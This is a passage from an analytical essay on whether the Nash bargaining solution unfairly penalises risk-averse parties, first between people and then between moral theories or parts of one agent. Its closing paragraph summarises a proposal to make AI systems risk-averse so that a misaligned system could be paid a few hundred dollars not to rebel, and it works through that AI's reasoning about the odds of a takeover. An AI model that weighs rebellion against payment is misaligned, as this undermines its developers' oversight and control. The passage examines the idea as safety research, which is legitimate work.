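They construct this tougher party by lowering the utility of every deal short of the whole pie, most of all for the poorest deals, while leaving the utility of disagreement unchanged. Poor deals are then worse compared with good ones, which makes the party more cautious in choosing among risky deals. But every deal short of the whole pie is also closer in utility to disagreement, so the party has less to lose if the talks fail.

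For example, take a party whose utility is 1.25y^0.4 − 0.25 for shares above 10 cents and a straight line from zero below that. It is more risk-averse than the square-root party about any gamble that guarantees at least 10 cents. It values a coin toss between 20 cents and a dollar at 51 cents, compared with 52 for the square-root party. But it values a coin toss between nothing and a dollar at 28 cents, compared with 25 for the square-root party. Its elasticity is above the square-root party's one-half at every share below a dollar, so it gets more than the square-root party against every opponent. Against a risk-neutral opponent, it gets 36 cents instead of 33.

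The reversal persists even when the range of exempt outcomes is made smaller. If the utility of the earlier party with a sharp kink reaches 0.99 at the first cent of a dollar, instead of 0.9 at the tenth cent, that party gets one cent against a risk-neutral opponent. It is risk-neutral about every gamble that guarantees it at least a cent. The square-root party is more cautious about all those gambles, yet it still gets 33 cents. The original conclusion returns only when no outcomes are exempt.

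The 1981 theorem still holds, because it compares parties where one is more risk-averse than the other over every gamble, including gambles that could leave them with nothing. It doesn't imply that people who are cautious about most risks are weak bargainers.

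## Whether the smaller share is unfair

If the Nash solution is only a forecast of what two people will agree to, the square-root party's third of a dollar can be judged only for accuracy. Fairness becomes an issue when someone uses the solution to decide the division or to tell the parties what they ought to accept.

### Forecasts and rulings

Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, grants that the Nash solution has "no merit as an ethical concept" but doesn't see this as a problem. For Binmore, the solution is meant to predict what two self-interested people would agree to under ideal conditions, and it should be judged only on whether it is accurate, as 2 + 2 = 4 would be. He traces the ethical reading to Howard Raiffa, who in 1953 compared several sets of axioms, including Nash's, as possible bases for a fair arbitration scheme. But Nash had already encouraged that reading in 1950 by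 writing of agreements that rational parties might accept "as fair bargains."

An arbitrator who awards one party 67 cents and the other 33 because the second dislikes gambling has to justify that split to the second party. Peitler suggests reading Nash's axioms as qualities people would want in an arbitrator, and notes that the international division of the American Arbitration Association handled over ten thousand cases in 2022, with claims of almost $16 billion. The association reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases. Peitler takes this to support the view that fairness means equal consideration, which need not produce equal outcomes. The figure also suggests that arbitrators mostly decide which side is right, which doesn't depend on either side's taste for gambling. The Nash solution is a more plausible rule where neither side has a prior claim,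 as with a windfall.

Some philosophers deny that predicting the outcome of a bargain is separate from judging whether it is fair. Gauthier's *Morals by agreement* (1986) treats justice as a rational disposition to cooperate and derives the terms of cooperation from an ideal bargain among everyone concerned, so the terms that rational bargainers would accept are the just ones. If such a theory used the Nash solution, its prediction that risk-averse people will get less would also be a judgment that they should get less.

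According to *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of justice based on bargaining leaves little room for redistribution if the parties' fallbacks reflect their strength in a state of nature. The philosopher Brian Barry calls such a theory "justice as mutual advantage," and by the entry's account it fails any minimal standard of impartiality. Risk aversion raises a further complaint, because it lowers a party's share even when both parties have the same fallback.

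### A rich party and a poor one

Game theorists have argued since the 1950s about a rich person and a poor one who can divide $100 if they agree on how to do it. Suppose the rich party is risk-neutral over such a sum, and the poor party's utility is the natural logarithm of its total wealth. If the poor party starts with w dollars and gets y of the $100, the Nash solution maximises

(100 − y) · log(1 + y/w).

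The table shows the result for four levels of starting wealth. The last column gives the party's utility gain as a fraction of what it would gain from the whole $100.

| Wealth before the bargain | Certainty equivalent of a coin toss for $100 | Share of the $100 | Fraction of largest possible utility gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $48.8 | $49.4 | 51% |
| $100 | $41.4 | $45.5 | 54% |
| $10 | $23.2 | $34.2 | 62% |
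| $1 | $9.0 | $23.1 | 69% |

The party has the same utility function for wealth in every row, so poverty alone accounts for the fall in its share. The result does not depend on the rich party being risk-neutral. If one party has $1,000, the other has $10, and both have the same logarithmic utility function, the rich party gets about $65 and the poor one about $35.

Bargaining also magnifies any loss the poor party has already suffered. If a party with $10 loses $5 before the talks begin, its share falls from $34.2 to $30.5, leaving it almost $9 worse off in total. Its share falls because the loss makes it more cautious about the sum at stake. Under any risk-sensitive solution, a party whose absolute risk aversion falls as its wealth rises ends up worse off by at least the amount it lost.

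The traditional defence is that the solution is meant only to be fair given the parties' strategic positions. On this view, a critic who wants more for the poor party is expecting a fair procedure to repair an unfair situation. Defenders add that if the rich party cared about the poor one, the rich party's utility function would reflect this, and the division would be more equal. This is a reasonable account of what a mediator can achieve between two people who are free to walk away, but it is an odd account of fairness, because it makes the poor party's entitlement depend on how generous the rich party feels.

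Moehler (2010), in *The (Stabilized) Nash Bargaining Solution as a Principle of Distributive Justice*, starts from the charge that the Nash solution conflicts with moral intuitions about distribution, citing John Rawls and Amartya Sen for examples of this criticism. Moehler proposes raising each party to a minimum standard of living first, then applying the Nash solution only to what is left. Suppose the minimum is $30 and the poor party has $10. That party first gets $20. Dividing the remaining $80 from the new starting point gives it about $33 more, for a total of about $53, compared with $34 under the ordinary solution.

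Moehler defends this rule only for certain situations, where moral reasoning reduces to instrumental reasoning. Moehler argues that rational people would choose it in Rawls's original position, where they pick principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. The rule answers the complaint about need better than the traditional defence does. But if both parties are below the minimum and the surplus is too small to lift them both to it, Moehler falls back on the ordinary Nash solution. This again penalises people for being poorer, when they are least able to bear it. The rule also does not help a cautious party that is already above the minimum.

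### The timid millionaire

Suppose a millionaire hates gambling, even for $100, and chooses among lotteries over that sum exactly as the party with $10 does. Both then have the same utility curve over the $100, so against the same opponent each gets $34.2 under the Nash solution.

Most people would treat the poor party and the millionaire differently. The poor party has a case for more than half the money because it needs the money more. The millionaire has no such case, but it isn't clear why a strong dislike of gambling should cost anyone $16 when nobody is going to gamble. No rule based only on the set of utility pairs and the disagreement point can make this distinction. Binmore calls the restriction to this information an implicit axiom, in addition to those Nash listed. The economist John Roemer has criticised the information as too limited a basis for judgements of justice. *Normative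 Economics and Economic Justice* points out that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions require a fair coin toss for an indivisible prize even if the prize would pay one party ten times as much as the other.

The objection that attitude to risk is irrelevant to what a party deserves is most convincing for the millionaire. An arbitrator who can impose a division removes the danger that the talks will break down, which was the only gamble the party faced. The parties do have to agree to arbitration first, and a bold party who expects 67 cents from bargaining probably won't submit to an arbitrator known to award 50. But that is another forecast of what people will accept, and it doesn't show that an award of 50 cents would be unfair.

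The charge of unfairness does not apply to every bargain. In Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl's experiments, the agreement exposed residual claimants to real risk, and a more cautious person suffers more from bearing it. Extra pay compensates that person for this burden, which a riskless agreement does not impose.

### Fractions of utility and equal concessions

Defenders of the Nash division can point out that the cautious party in the running example does better than its 33 cents suggest. Its utility is √(1/3), or 58% of what it would get from the whole dollar, while its opponent gets 67%. An even split would give the cautious party 71% and its opponent only 50%, so by this measure the even split is less equal than the Nash division.

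Gauthier based a theory of justice on fractions of this kind. In *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (Gauthier 1979), each person's utility range runs from what they would get without an agreement to the most they could get if the others did no worse than without one. A concession is the proportion of this range that a person gives up. Under the Nash division, the cautious party concedes 42% and the bold one 33%, compared with 29% and 50% under the even split. Gauthier favours the agreement that makes the largest concession as small as possible, which here means that each party concedes 38%. With two parties this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky division, so the cautious party still bears some of the penalty for risk aversion.

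The argument for the rule is that no agreement is possible unless someone concedes at least this much. If this concession were irrational for one person, it would be irrational for everyone, because a policy that is rational for one is rational for all. But it is rational to reach an agreement, so it must be rational to make the concession, and nobody has a reason to make a larger one.

Binmore objects that the argument, as Gauthier restated it in 1986, uses "concession" in two senses. If a concession is a proportion of a utility range, then of course people who maximise their utility also minimise their concessions. But the claim that nobody will expect others to concede more than they would themselves is about how rational people see one another. That claim is plausible for people in identical circumstances, but the argument needs it to hold for people whose circumstances are merely equivalent.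 A critic of the division would dispute that a rich and a poor party who each give up 38% of their ranges are in equivalent circumstances.

(According to Moehler, Gauthier later held that the real work in justifying this solution for the social contract was to show that it coincides with Nash's, which it does not in the running example.)

The table for the poor party shows the problem with judging fairness by such fractions. As the party's wealth falls from $1,000 to $1, its share of the money falls from $49 to $23, but its fraction of its largest possible gain rises from 51% to 69%. By that measure, the party gets a better deal when it is poorer. The fraction rises because the first few dollars matter so much to a person with almost nothing that even a bad deal provides most of the benefit of the best one.

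For the timid millionaire, a utility of 58% measures only an attitude to lotteries. It means that the millionaire would accept 33 cents in place of a 58% chance of a dollar, not that 33 cents does the millionaire 58% as much good as a dollar. Binmore parodies the use of arbitrary utility scales to show that a deal is fair. If each party's scale is set to 0 at disagreement and 1 at the Nash solution, each party gains one unit, so the solution is supposedly fair. The same method would make any other agreement that benefits both parties look fair.

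Another defence is that the Nash solution takes people's preferences as they are. Gauthier insists on this for bargaining in general, and refuses to replace what people want with what they would want if they were more considerate. An arbitrator who told the cautious party that its fear of gambling was foolish could be accused of paternalism. But the party also prefers a certain 50 cents to a certain 33, which has nothing to do with lotteries. An arbitrator who awards it 50 cents without asking about lotteries doesn't override any view it has about the divisions on offer.

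Preferences are an even weaker justification for the smaller share when a party's utility curve reflects need. A poor party's choices show how badly it wants the first few dollars, and the Nash solution gives it less money because of this.

### Whether a correction needs a common measure

Nash's defenders have a stronger reply to anyone who wants to adjust the shares for need. The adjustment requires comparing what a dollar does for one person with what it does for another, and Nash's axioms exclude such comparisons by design. Binmore thinks ethical decisions require them, and that the Nash solution therefore can't be an ethical rule. But he also warns against declaring that a utility scale measures need or desert without a theory of how to measure them, like the one von Neumann and Morgenstern gave for preferences over lotteries. Without such a theory, nobody can tell which value judgements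 are hidden in the numbers.

A common measure would not be enough by itself either. Suppose the logarithmic utilities of the parties with $1,000 and $10 truly measure how much good money does each of them. Maximizing the sum of their utilities would give the poor party the whole $100. Making their gains equal would give the poor party only 99 cents, because a dollar does about as much good for someone with $10 as $99 does for someone with $1,000. The Nash solution gives the poor party $35. Anyone who wants to help the poor party therefore has to defend both the measure and a particular way of using it.

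Peitler and Schlag look for a measure in people's preferences about options that are not currently available. In an example they take from the economist David Pearce, four of five kindergarten children prefer an option that gives them 1,001 toys each to one that gives them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only the second option would cure. The children's rankings of these two options favour the extra toys. But if the scale also covers options in which one of the other four children dies, a single toy is worth almost nothing on it. Widening the scale can therefore reveal a need that the two available options hide. The scale still comes from choices among lotteries, however, so it would not distinguish the poor party from a rich one that made the same choices throughout the wider range.

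In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti defends the Nash solution as just without assuming a common measure of the parties' utilities. The argument relies on a principle named after Patrick Suppes and Sen. Under this principle, one pair of utilities is better than another if it gives both parties more, or would do so if the two utilities in the other pair were swapped. Mariotti proves that this principle, combined with scale invariance, leads to the Nash solution and can replace the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

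In the running example, scale invariance permits multiplying the risk-neutral party's utility by 1.1. The Nash division then gives the parties utilities of 0.73 and 0.58, and the even split gives them 0.55 and 0.71. Swapping the even split's utilities gives 0.71 and 0.55, which is worse for both parties than the Nash division. A suitable scale rules out any other division in the same way, but no scale rules out the Nash division, because it has the largest product of utilities.

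Swapping the two parties' utilities is the weak point, because it assumes that 0.71 means the same for both, and scale invariance implies that it doesn't. If utilities are scaled so that both parties get the same utility from 50 cents, no other division beats the even split. Someone who thinks that 50 cents does both parties equal good can therefore accept the Suppes–Sen principle and still reject the cautious party's smaller share.

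People seem to find Nash's formula attractive as a compromise. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) asked participants to choose among health policies that affected three groups. In one scenario, one policy cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two, while another cut it by $51 for all three. The first policy has the larger sum of savings, but the second has the larger product. When the sum and the product favored different policies, participants strongly preferred the one with the larger product.

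But the numbers they saw were dollars, days, minutes and years, which didn't reflect anyone's attitude to risk. When two people divide $100, the product of the dollar amounts is largest at $50 each, however cautious either of them is. If the finding applies to bargaining at all, it supports an even split more than a smaller share for the more risk-averse person.

The reply about common measures also overlooks rules that don't use utility scales. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* explains that this test needs only each person's ranking of the bundles, so it doesn't depend on utility comparisons or attitudes to risk. The only envy-free division of a sum of money is an even split, which the timid millionaire could reasonably ask for. Binmore rejects this approach because it ignores how much each person benefits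 from their bundle.

That objection matters more for the poor party. An even split of the $100 is envy-free only if the parties' existing wealth is not counted. If it is counted, someone who started with $10 would still envy someone with $1,000, even after receiving the whole $100. An arbitrator therefore has to decide whether the dispute is about the $100 or about all $1,110.

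## Nash bargaining among the values or parts of one agent

A single agent whose values conflict can treat each value as a party to a Nash bargain and do what the parties would agree on. No negotiation takes place, but the calculation is the same as for two people dividing a dollar, so a value that comes with risk aversion can get less of the agent's time or money. In this section, a component is any value, moral theory or part of the agent that is treated as a party.

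### Two proposals

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider someone who must act while unsure which moral theory is true. This person has a credence, or degree of belief, in each theory. The most popular advice is to choose the act with the highest expected choiceworthiness. An act's choiceworthiness under a theory is how strong the reasons for it are according to that theory, and its expected choiceworthiness is the average across theories, weighted by the person's credences. Taking this average requires a common unit of choiceworthiness, and it isn't obvious what unit a theory about rights could share with one about total happiness.

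The Nash solution is scale-invariant, so it needs no shared unit. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat each theory as a party, with a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function that represents the theory's ranking of acts and gambles. For two theories, the person should choose the act a that maximises

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ · (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the credences. This is a weighted Nash solution, and it extends to any number of theories. Describing one theory as two identical copies makes no difference, because the copies' exponents add up to the original one.

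d₁ and d₂ are harder to specify, because there is no fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several possibilities. Each theory could get the available act that it ranks worst. Under what they call the random dictator, a lottery would select each theory with probability equal to the person's credence in it, and the person would then do whatever the selected theory ranks highest. Or the person could do nothing.

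Geometric rationality, an approach researcher Scott Garrabrant set out in 2022, arrives at the same formula by taking two averages. The agent first takes the ordinary average of each component's utility over the possible outcomes. It then takes the geometric average of these averages across the components, weighting each by its share of the agent. With equal weights, the geometric average of 2 and 8 is √(2 × 8) = 4, while the ordinary average is 5. If every component's utility is zero at disagreement, the geometric average is the weighted Nash product.

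In logarithms, both proposals select the option with the largest value of

p₁ log(u₁(a) − d₁) + p₂ log(u₂(a) − d₂).

In one of Garrabrant's examples, two-thirds of an agent wants to save the world and one-third wants to play video games. If both utilities are linear in time, the agent works two-thirds of the time and plays for the rest. Now suppose the agent could be in any of five equally likely kinds of world. An hour of work does twice as much good in the second kind as in the first, three times as much in the third, and so on. The agent makes one plan that covers all five. The table shows how much it works in each world under the Nash solution.

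| Kind of world | Time spent working, with games as one component | Time spent working, with games as five components |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 67% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% |

When the games side is a single component, it counts only total playing time, so the plan puts all the play in the worlds where work achieves least. Garrabrant considers this a mistake. People who want to play games usually want to play them in the world they are in, and someone who has to work all day gets nothing from the games they would have played in a different world. The second plan therefore has a separate games component for each kind of world. Each component has a weight of 1/15 and counts only the play in its own kind of world.

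To derive the second plan, let qᵢ be the fraction of time spent working in the ith kind of world, and let W = q₁ + 2q₂ + 3q₃ + 4q₄ + 5q₅ be the good that the work does. The plan has to maximise

W¹⁰ · (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)(1 − q₄)(1 − q₅).

Multiplying each factor (1 − qᵢ) by the constant 10i doesn't affect which plan is best, and the fifteen factors then add up to 150 under every plan. Fifteen positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are all equal, so each must be 10, which gives qᵢ = 1 − 1/i.

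### A cautious aggregator

In this kind of bargain, the components can be risk-averse, and so can the rule that combines them, called the aggregator. A component is risk-averse if its utility is concave in the agent's time or money, like √y in the running example. The aggregator is risk-averse if it ranks a moderate gain for every component above a large gain for one and a small gain for another. The logarithm makes the Nash aggregator risk-averse even if every component is risk-neutral.

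Greaves and Cotton-Barratt criticize the aggregator. In their example, someone has equal credence in two theories and must choose between two acts. The value of the first act depends on a claim that is as likely to be true as false. If the claim is true, the act is worth 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second, and if it is false, the values are reversed. The second act is worth 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second either way.

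If the two theories' values are comparable, each act has an expected value of 1.5, so someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness will be indifferent between them. Nash bargaining favours the first act, which is worth 1.5 on average according to both theories, over the second, which is worth 2 according to one theory and 1 according to the other. With the disagreement point at zero, the weighted Nash product is 1.5 for the first act and √2, or about 1.41, for the second. (The working paper gives the base-2 logarithms of these products, 0.58 and 0.5.) Neither theory is risk-averse here, so the preference for the first act comes entirely from the aggregation rule.

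Moore and colleagues describe a family of rules in which a number α sets how strongly inequality is penalized. When α is 0, the rule maximizes the sum of the gains. When α is 1, it maximizes the Nash product, and as α grows without limit, only the smallest gain counts. The result is independent of the unit of each component's utility only when α is 1. An agent that lowered α a little because it found the Nash rule too cautious would therefore need a common unit, which bargaining was meant to avoid.

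The aggregator's caution is attractive because it can favour splitting a donation between causes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who is torn between a charity that fights poverty and one that helps animals because he is unsure how much animal suffering counts. Many people in his position want to split the money. If value rises linearly with the amount given, maximising expected choiceworthiness requires James to give everything to one charity, except in a tie. The Nash solution instead splits the money in proportion to his credences, at least if the disagreement point for each theory is the act it ranks worst.

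However, if James's credences are equal, tossing a coin for the whole sum gives each theory the same expected utility as an even split, so the two options have the same Nash product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy to toss a coin. One defence of the Nash solution is that if many donors tossed coins, the charities would end up sharing the money anyway. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this defence uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a problem of coordination among donors.

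If either theory is averse to risk in money, the coin toss is ruled out, because a certain half is worth more to that theory than an even chance of everything. If only one theory is risk-averse, it also gets less than half of the money. With square-root utility, for example, it gets a third.

Preferring a coin toss to either of its outcomes also violates the Independence axiom of expected utility theory. According to this axiom, someone who is indifferent between two options should be indifferent to swapping one for the other inside a lottery. Suppose James is indifferent between giving everything to charity A and giving everything to charity B. A coin toss between A and B should then be as good as a toss between A and A, which is just A. But if each theory's scale runs from 0 for the other charity to 1 for its own, A has a Nash product of 0 and the coin toss has ½.

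Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count this violation as an objection in itself, because any rule that differs from maximising expected choiceworthiness must break one of the axioms. Peitler does object to preferring the coin toss, and the objection applies to a single agent as much as to an arbitrator.

Garrabrant rejects Independence and defends this with the example of a married couple. Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob wants to move to Boston, but there is an 80% chance that Bob will be offered a job in California, which he would like much better than either. Suppose Alice's utilities for Atlanta, Boston and California are 3, 2 and 2, Bob's are 1, 3 and 10, and disagreement is worth zero to both. If California were not a possibility, they would choose Boston over Atlanta, because the product of their utilities is 6 for Boston and 3 for Atlanta.

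While the job offer is still undecided, they have to choose a fallback. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice's average utility is 2.2 and Bob's is 8.2, for a product of 18.0. With Boston, the averages are 2 and 8.6, for a product of 17.2. The chance of moving to California therefore changes their choice between the other two cities, which violates Independence. Garrabrant considers the change reasonable, because Bob already does very well in the most likely case.

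The usual objection is that someone could exploit such a couple. After the job falls through, they are left to choose between Atlanta and Boston, and a stranger could charge them a penny to switch to Boston. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because they would stick to the plan that was fair when they made it. This protects them from the stranger, but Bob gives up Boston in return for a chance that didn't work out.

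### A cautious component

Suppose an agent has 12 free hours to divide between two components with equal weight. One has utility linear in its hours and the other has square-root utility, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. This is the same problem as the running example, so the linear component gets 8 hours and the risk-averse one gets 4.

Giving the cautious component a weight of 2/3 restores an equal division, as it does in a bargain between two people. When one component has utility y^b and the other has linear utility, the first needs a weight of 1/(1 + b), which is 0.8 for a fourth-root utility.

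But a weight that corrects one decision can distort another. Suppose the same components also disagree about whether to move abroad. If failing to agree gives each component its worse outcome, each faces only two outcomes, so caution is no disadvantage. Equal weights would then give each component an even chance of deciding, whereas a weight of 2/3 gives the cautious one a two-thirds chance. If the components are moral theories, their weights are also meant to be credences, so an agent that considers two theories equally likely would have to act as if one were twice as likely as the other.

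The disagreement point also affects the penalty. If disagreement means tossing a coin to decide which component controls all 12 hours, the linear component values the toss at 6 hours and the cautious one values it at 3. Let y be the cautious component's share of the time. The Nash solution maximises

(1 − y − ½) · (√y − ½),

which gives y ≈ 0.37, compared with 0.333 when disagreement leaves both with nothing. The cautious component gets about 4.4 hours. The sums are the same as for the claimant who settled with an estate for $37 instead of going to court. A weight of about 0.60 is now enough to restore equality, since a component with more weight also has a better chance of winning the lottery.

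Another way to avoid the penalty is to give each component property rights. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose that each moral theory start with a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in it. If the theories can't agree on anything better, each theory's share goes to whatever that theory recommends. In their main example, Jane is torn between giving her fortune to a deworming programme and giving it to local soup kitchens, and the proposal divides the money in proportion to her credences.

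With equal property rights, each component in the 12-hour example owns 6 hours. No deal can give one component more without taking time from the other, so both keep their 6 hours whatever their attitudes to risk. Caution affects only how they divide the gains from cooperation. If coordinating their plans would save the agent 3 hours, the cautious component would get 1.46 of them under the Nash solution, about two minutes less than an equal share of 1.5.

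This works less well for decisions that the agent can't divide. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flood that threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. The agent can block one shaft and save the animals there, or leave both open and save 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. One theory counts all the animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Each theory owns a lottery ticket that gives it an even chance of deciding. The lottery is worth 15 by the first theory and 7.5 by the second. Leaving both shafts open is worth 18 and 9 respectively, so it is better than the lottery by both theories.

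For such decisions, disagreement is again a gamble, and a theory that is averse to risk in the number of animals saved would justify accepting a worse compromise. If the theories can't agree, one version of the proposal runs the lottery. Another selects the act that was most likely to win the lottery, which removes the randomness but gives a theory with low credence no influence over that decision.

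Risk aversion can also increase a component's influence if an agreement might be worse for it than the status quo. For example, the agent might have to choose between two irreversible projects and doing nothing. A component that would rather do nothing than see the project it likes less go ahead gets better odds of its preferred project if it is risk-averse, as in the lottery for one prize.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness doesn't necessarily treat the cautious component better. The version that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use as their main comparison puts theories on the same scale by equalising the spread of their ratings of the options. If the agent equalises the range from worst to best, the rule is relative utilitarianism, and the cautious component gets only 3 of the 12 hours. If it equalises the standard deviation over all possible splits, weighted equally, the cautious component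 gets 4.5 hours, slightly more than under the Nash solution.

An agent that prefers a particular conclusion could describe a moral theory as more or less risk-averse than it is, much as a negotiator can misreport their own attitude to risk.

### One decision or many

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other main objection is that the Nash solution depends on how many decisions the agent considers together. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also spend a fixed budget on either helping homeless people or reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in two theories. The first slightly favours killing one to save two and strongly favours spending the budget on reducing extinction risk. The second slightly favours helping the homeless and is strongly against killing.

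If Jenny treats these as separate decisions, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. If she considers them together, the theories can trade. Their values for the four combinations are as follows.

| Combination | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund work on extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund work on extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
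| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

The Nash solution is now the second combination, in which each theory prevails on the issue it considers more important. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that nobody can plan a whole lifetime at once and any smaller grouping of decisions seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the agent should consider all the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can decide on any of the four combinations, so she should treat the choice among them as one problem.

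Grouping decisions also changes the penalty for caution. Suppose an agent has 12 free hours on each of two days, and the cautious component's utility is the square root of its total hours. If the agent divides both days at once, this component gets 8 of the 24 hours. If the agent divides them one day at a time, without looking ahead, the component gets 4 hours on the first day. Those hours act like existing wealth on the second day, when it gets another 5.4, for a total of 9.4. The cautious component therefore gets less time when the agent plans further ahead.

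A reluctance to concentrate play in a few worlds can hurt or help the games side, depending on whether the agent treats it as risk aversion in one component or as the separate claims of several. In the plan with a single, risk-neutral games component, Garrabrant's agent spends 40% of its time on games, averaged over the five worlds. If that component is instead risk-averse, with utility in each world equal to the square root of the playing time there, the agent plays in every world, but the average falls to 33% and the work component gains. Dividing the games side into five components also spreads play over every world, but it raises the average to 46% and leaves the work component worse off.

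In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that the bargaining approach was worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), is less negative. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt write that the approach is not obviously superior but "neither is it clearly inferior" (quoted by Kaczmarek and colleagues).

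### When "less" has a meaning

In the 12-hour example, the cautious component clearly gets fewer hours. But many conflicts between values don't involve dividing anything. Jenny's choice between killing one person and letting two die involves no shared resource, and the theories' utilities can't serve as one because their scales are arbitrary.

Part of the theorem still makes sense without a common resource. Suppose a component becomes more cautious about gambles but ranks riskless outcomes as before, and all agreements are riskless. Its opponent then does at least as well as before on the opponent's own unchanged scale. Because the agreement is efficient, if there is only one opponent and it gains, the cautious component gets an outcome that both it and its bolder version rank lower. We can therefore meaningfully say that a component would have done better if it had been bolder, but saying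 that it does worse than the other component requires a way to compare the two.

If the agent had a common measure of value for all its components, it could add up their gains and would have less reason to bargain. So anyone who uses such a measure to show that the Nash solution treats a cautious component unfairly also gives the agent a reason to consider maximising the total gain instead. That rule might give the cautious component even fewer hours, as it does when the agent equalises the ranges.

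Kaczmarek and colleagues' idea of proportional shares supports a more modest complaint, which requires comparing only the money each theory receives, not the good that each theory attributes to a dollar. Suppose someone has 60% credence in a theory with square-root utility for money and 40% in one with linear utility. If disagreement gives each theory its worst outcome, the first theory's cause receives 43% of the money under the Nash solution. If the disagreement point is the random dictator, it receives 50%. If the first theory were risk-neutral, its cause would receive 60% in both cases. Anyone who thinks spending should match credence therefore has a reason to object to the lower shares.

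Equal resources don't always mean equal treatment, though. Suppose the cautious component is a wish for rest, and its utility curve is concave because the first few hours of rest provide most of the benefit. Giving it 4 hours instead of 6 may then be a sensible use of the day. The case for a correction is stronger if the curve reflects only a dislike of gambling, as it did for the timid millionaire.

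### Whether a component can be wronged

Even when a component clearly gets less, this may not be unfair to it. A moral theory is a set of claims, and nothing goes well or badly for it. If James gives animals a third of his money instead of half, the animals may lose, but their claim on him depends on how much they suffer, not on the risk attitude of the theory that favors them. James may instead be wrong to let an irrelevant feature of that theory determine where his money goes.

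Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the talk of bargaining between theories metaphorical and propose choosing a disagreement point by whether it leads to satisfactory advice. On this approach, a cautious theory's smaller share may be a fault in the advice. A person who becomes more cautious is still the same person, but two theories that rank gambles differently are different theories, and the agent can have a separate credence in each. So no theory gets a smaller share by becoming more cautious.

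A person's wish to play games is closer to having an interest, because the person may feel frustrated when they can't play. But the same person benefits from the hours spent on something else. One person's gain doesn't make up for another's loss, which is much of why fairness between people matters, but a gain within one person's life often does make up for a loss in it, as when someone skips a holiday to finish a book they care about.

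The same difference weakens the case for giving up Independence. Alice's claim to fair treatment by Bob gives the couple a reason to choose Atlanta after the California job falls through. Garrabrant thinks it also makes sense for one person to treat their own preferences this way. But a person who wants both to live near family and to have an interesting job has no duty of fairness to favor the first wish just because the second nearly came true. They may still want a balanced life, but a single utility function could represent that desire without any bargaining.

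The argument is different if the components are people, as when a trustee chooses for several beneficiaries, or if the cautious party is a separate being that can be harmed. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, argues for training AI systems to be risk-averse in money and other resources. If a system turned out to have the wrong goals, developers could then pay it a small sum not to rebel. In the main example, the system's utility is 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. It expects a rebellion to have a 50% chance of winning vast resources and otherwise to leave it with nothing, and it puts the chance that humans would keep a promise to pay at 51%. An offer of about $394 would make it cooperate, whereas a risk-neutral system would demand more than half the universe. Forethought recommends paying much more than the minimum. A larger payment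 leaves a margin for error, and it may also be the ethical choice if AI systems are moral patients, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. The $394 is the system's reservation price, the least it would accept. A Nash split would also give it part of what humans gain from avoiding a rebellion.
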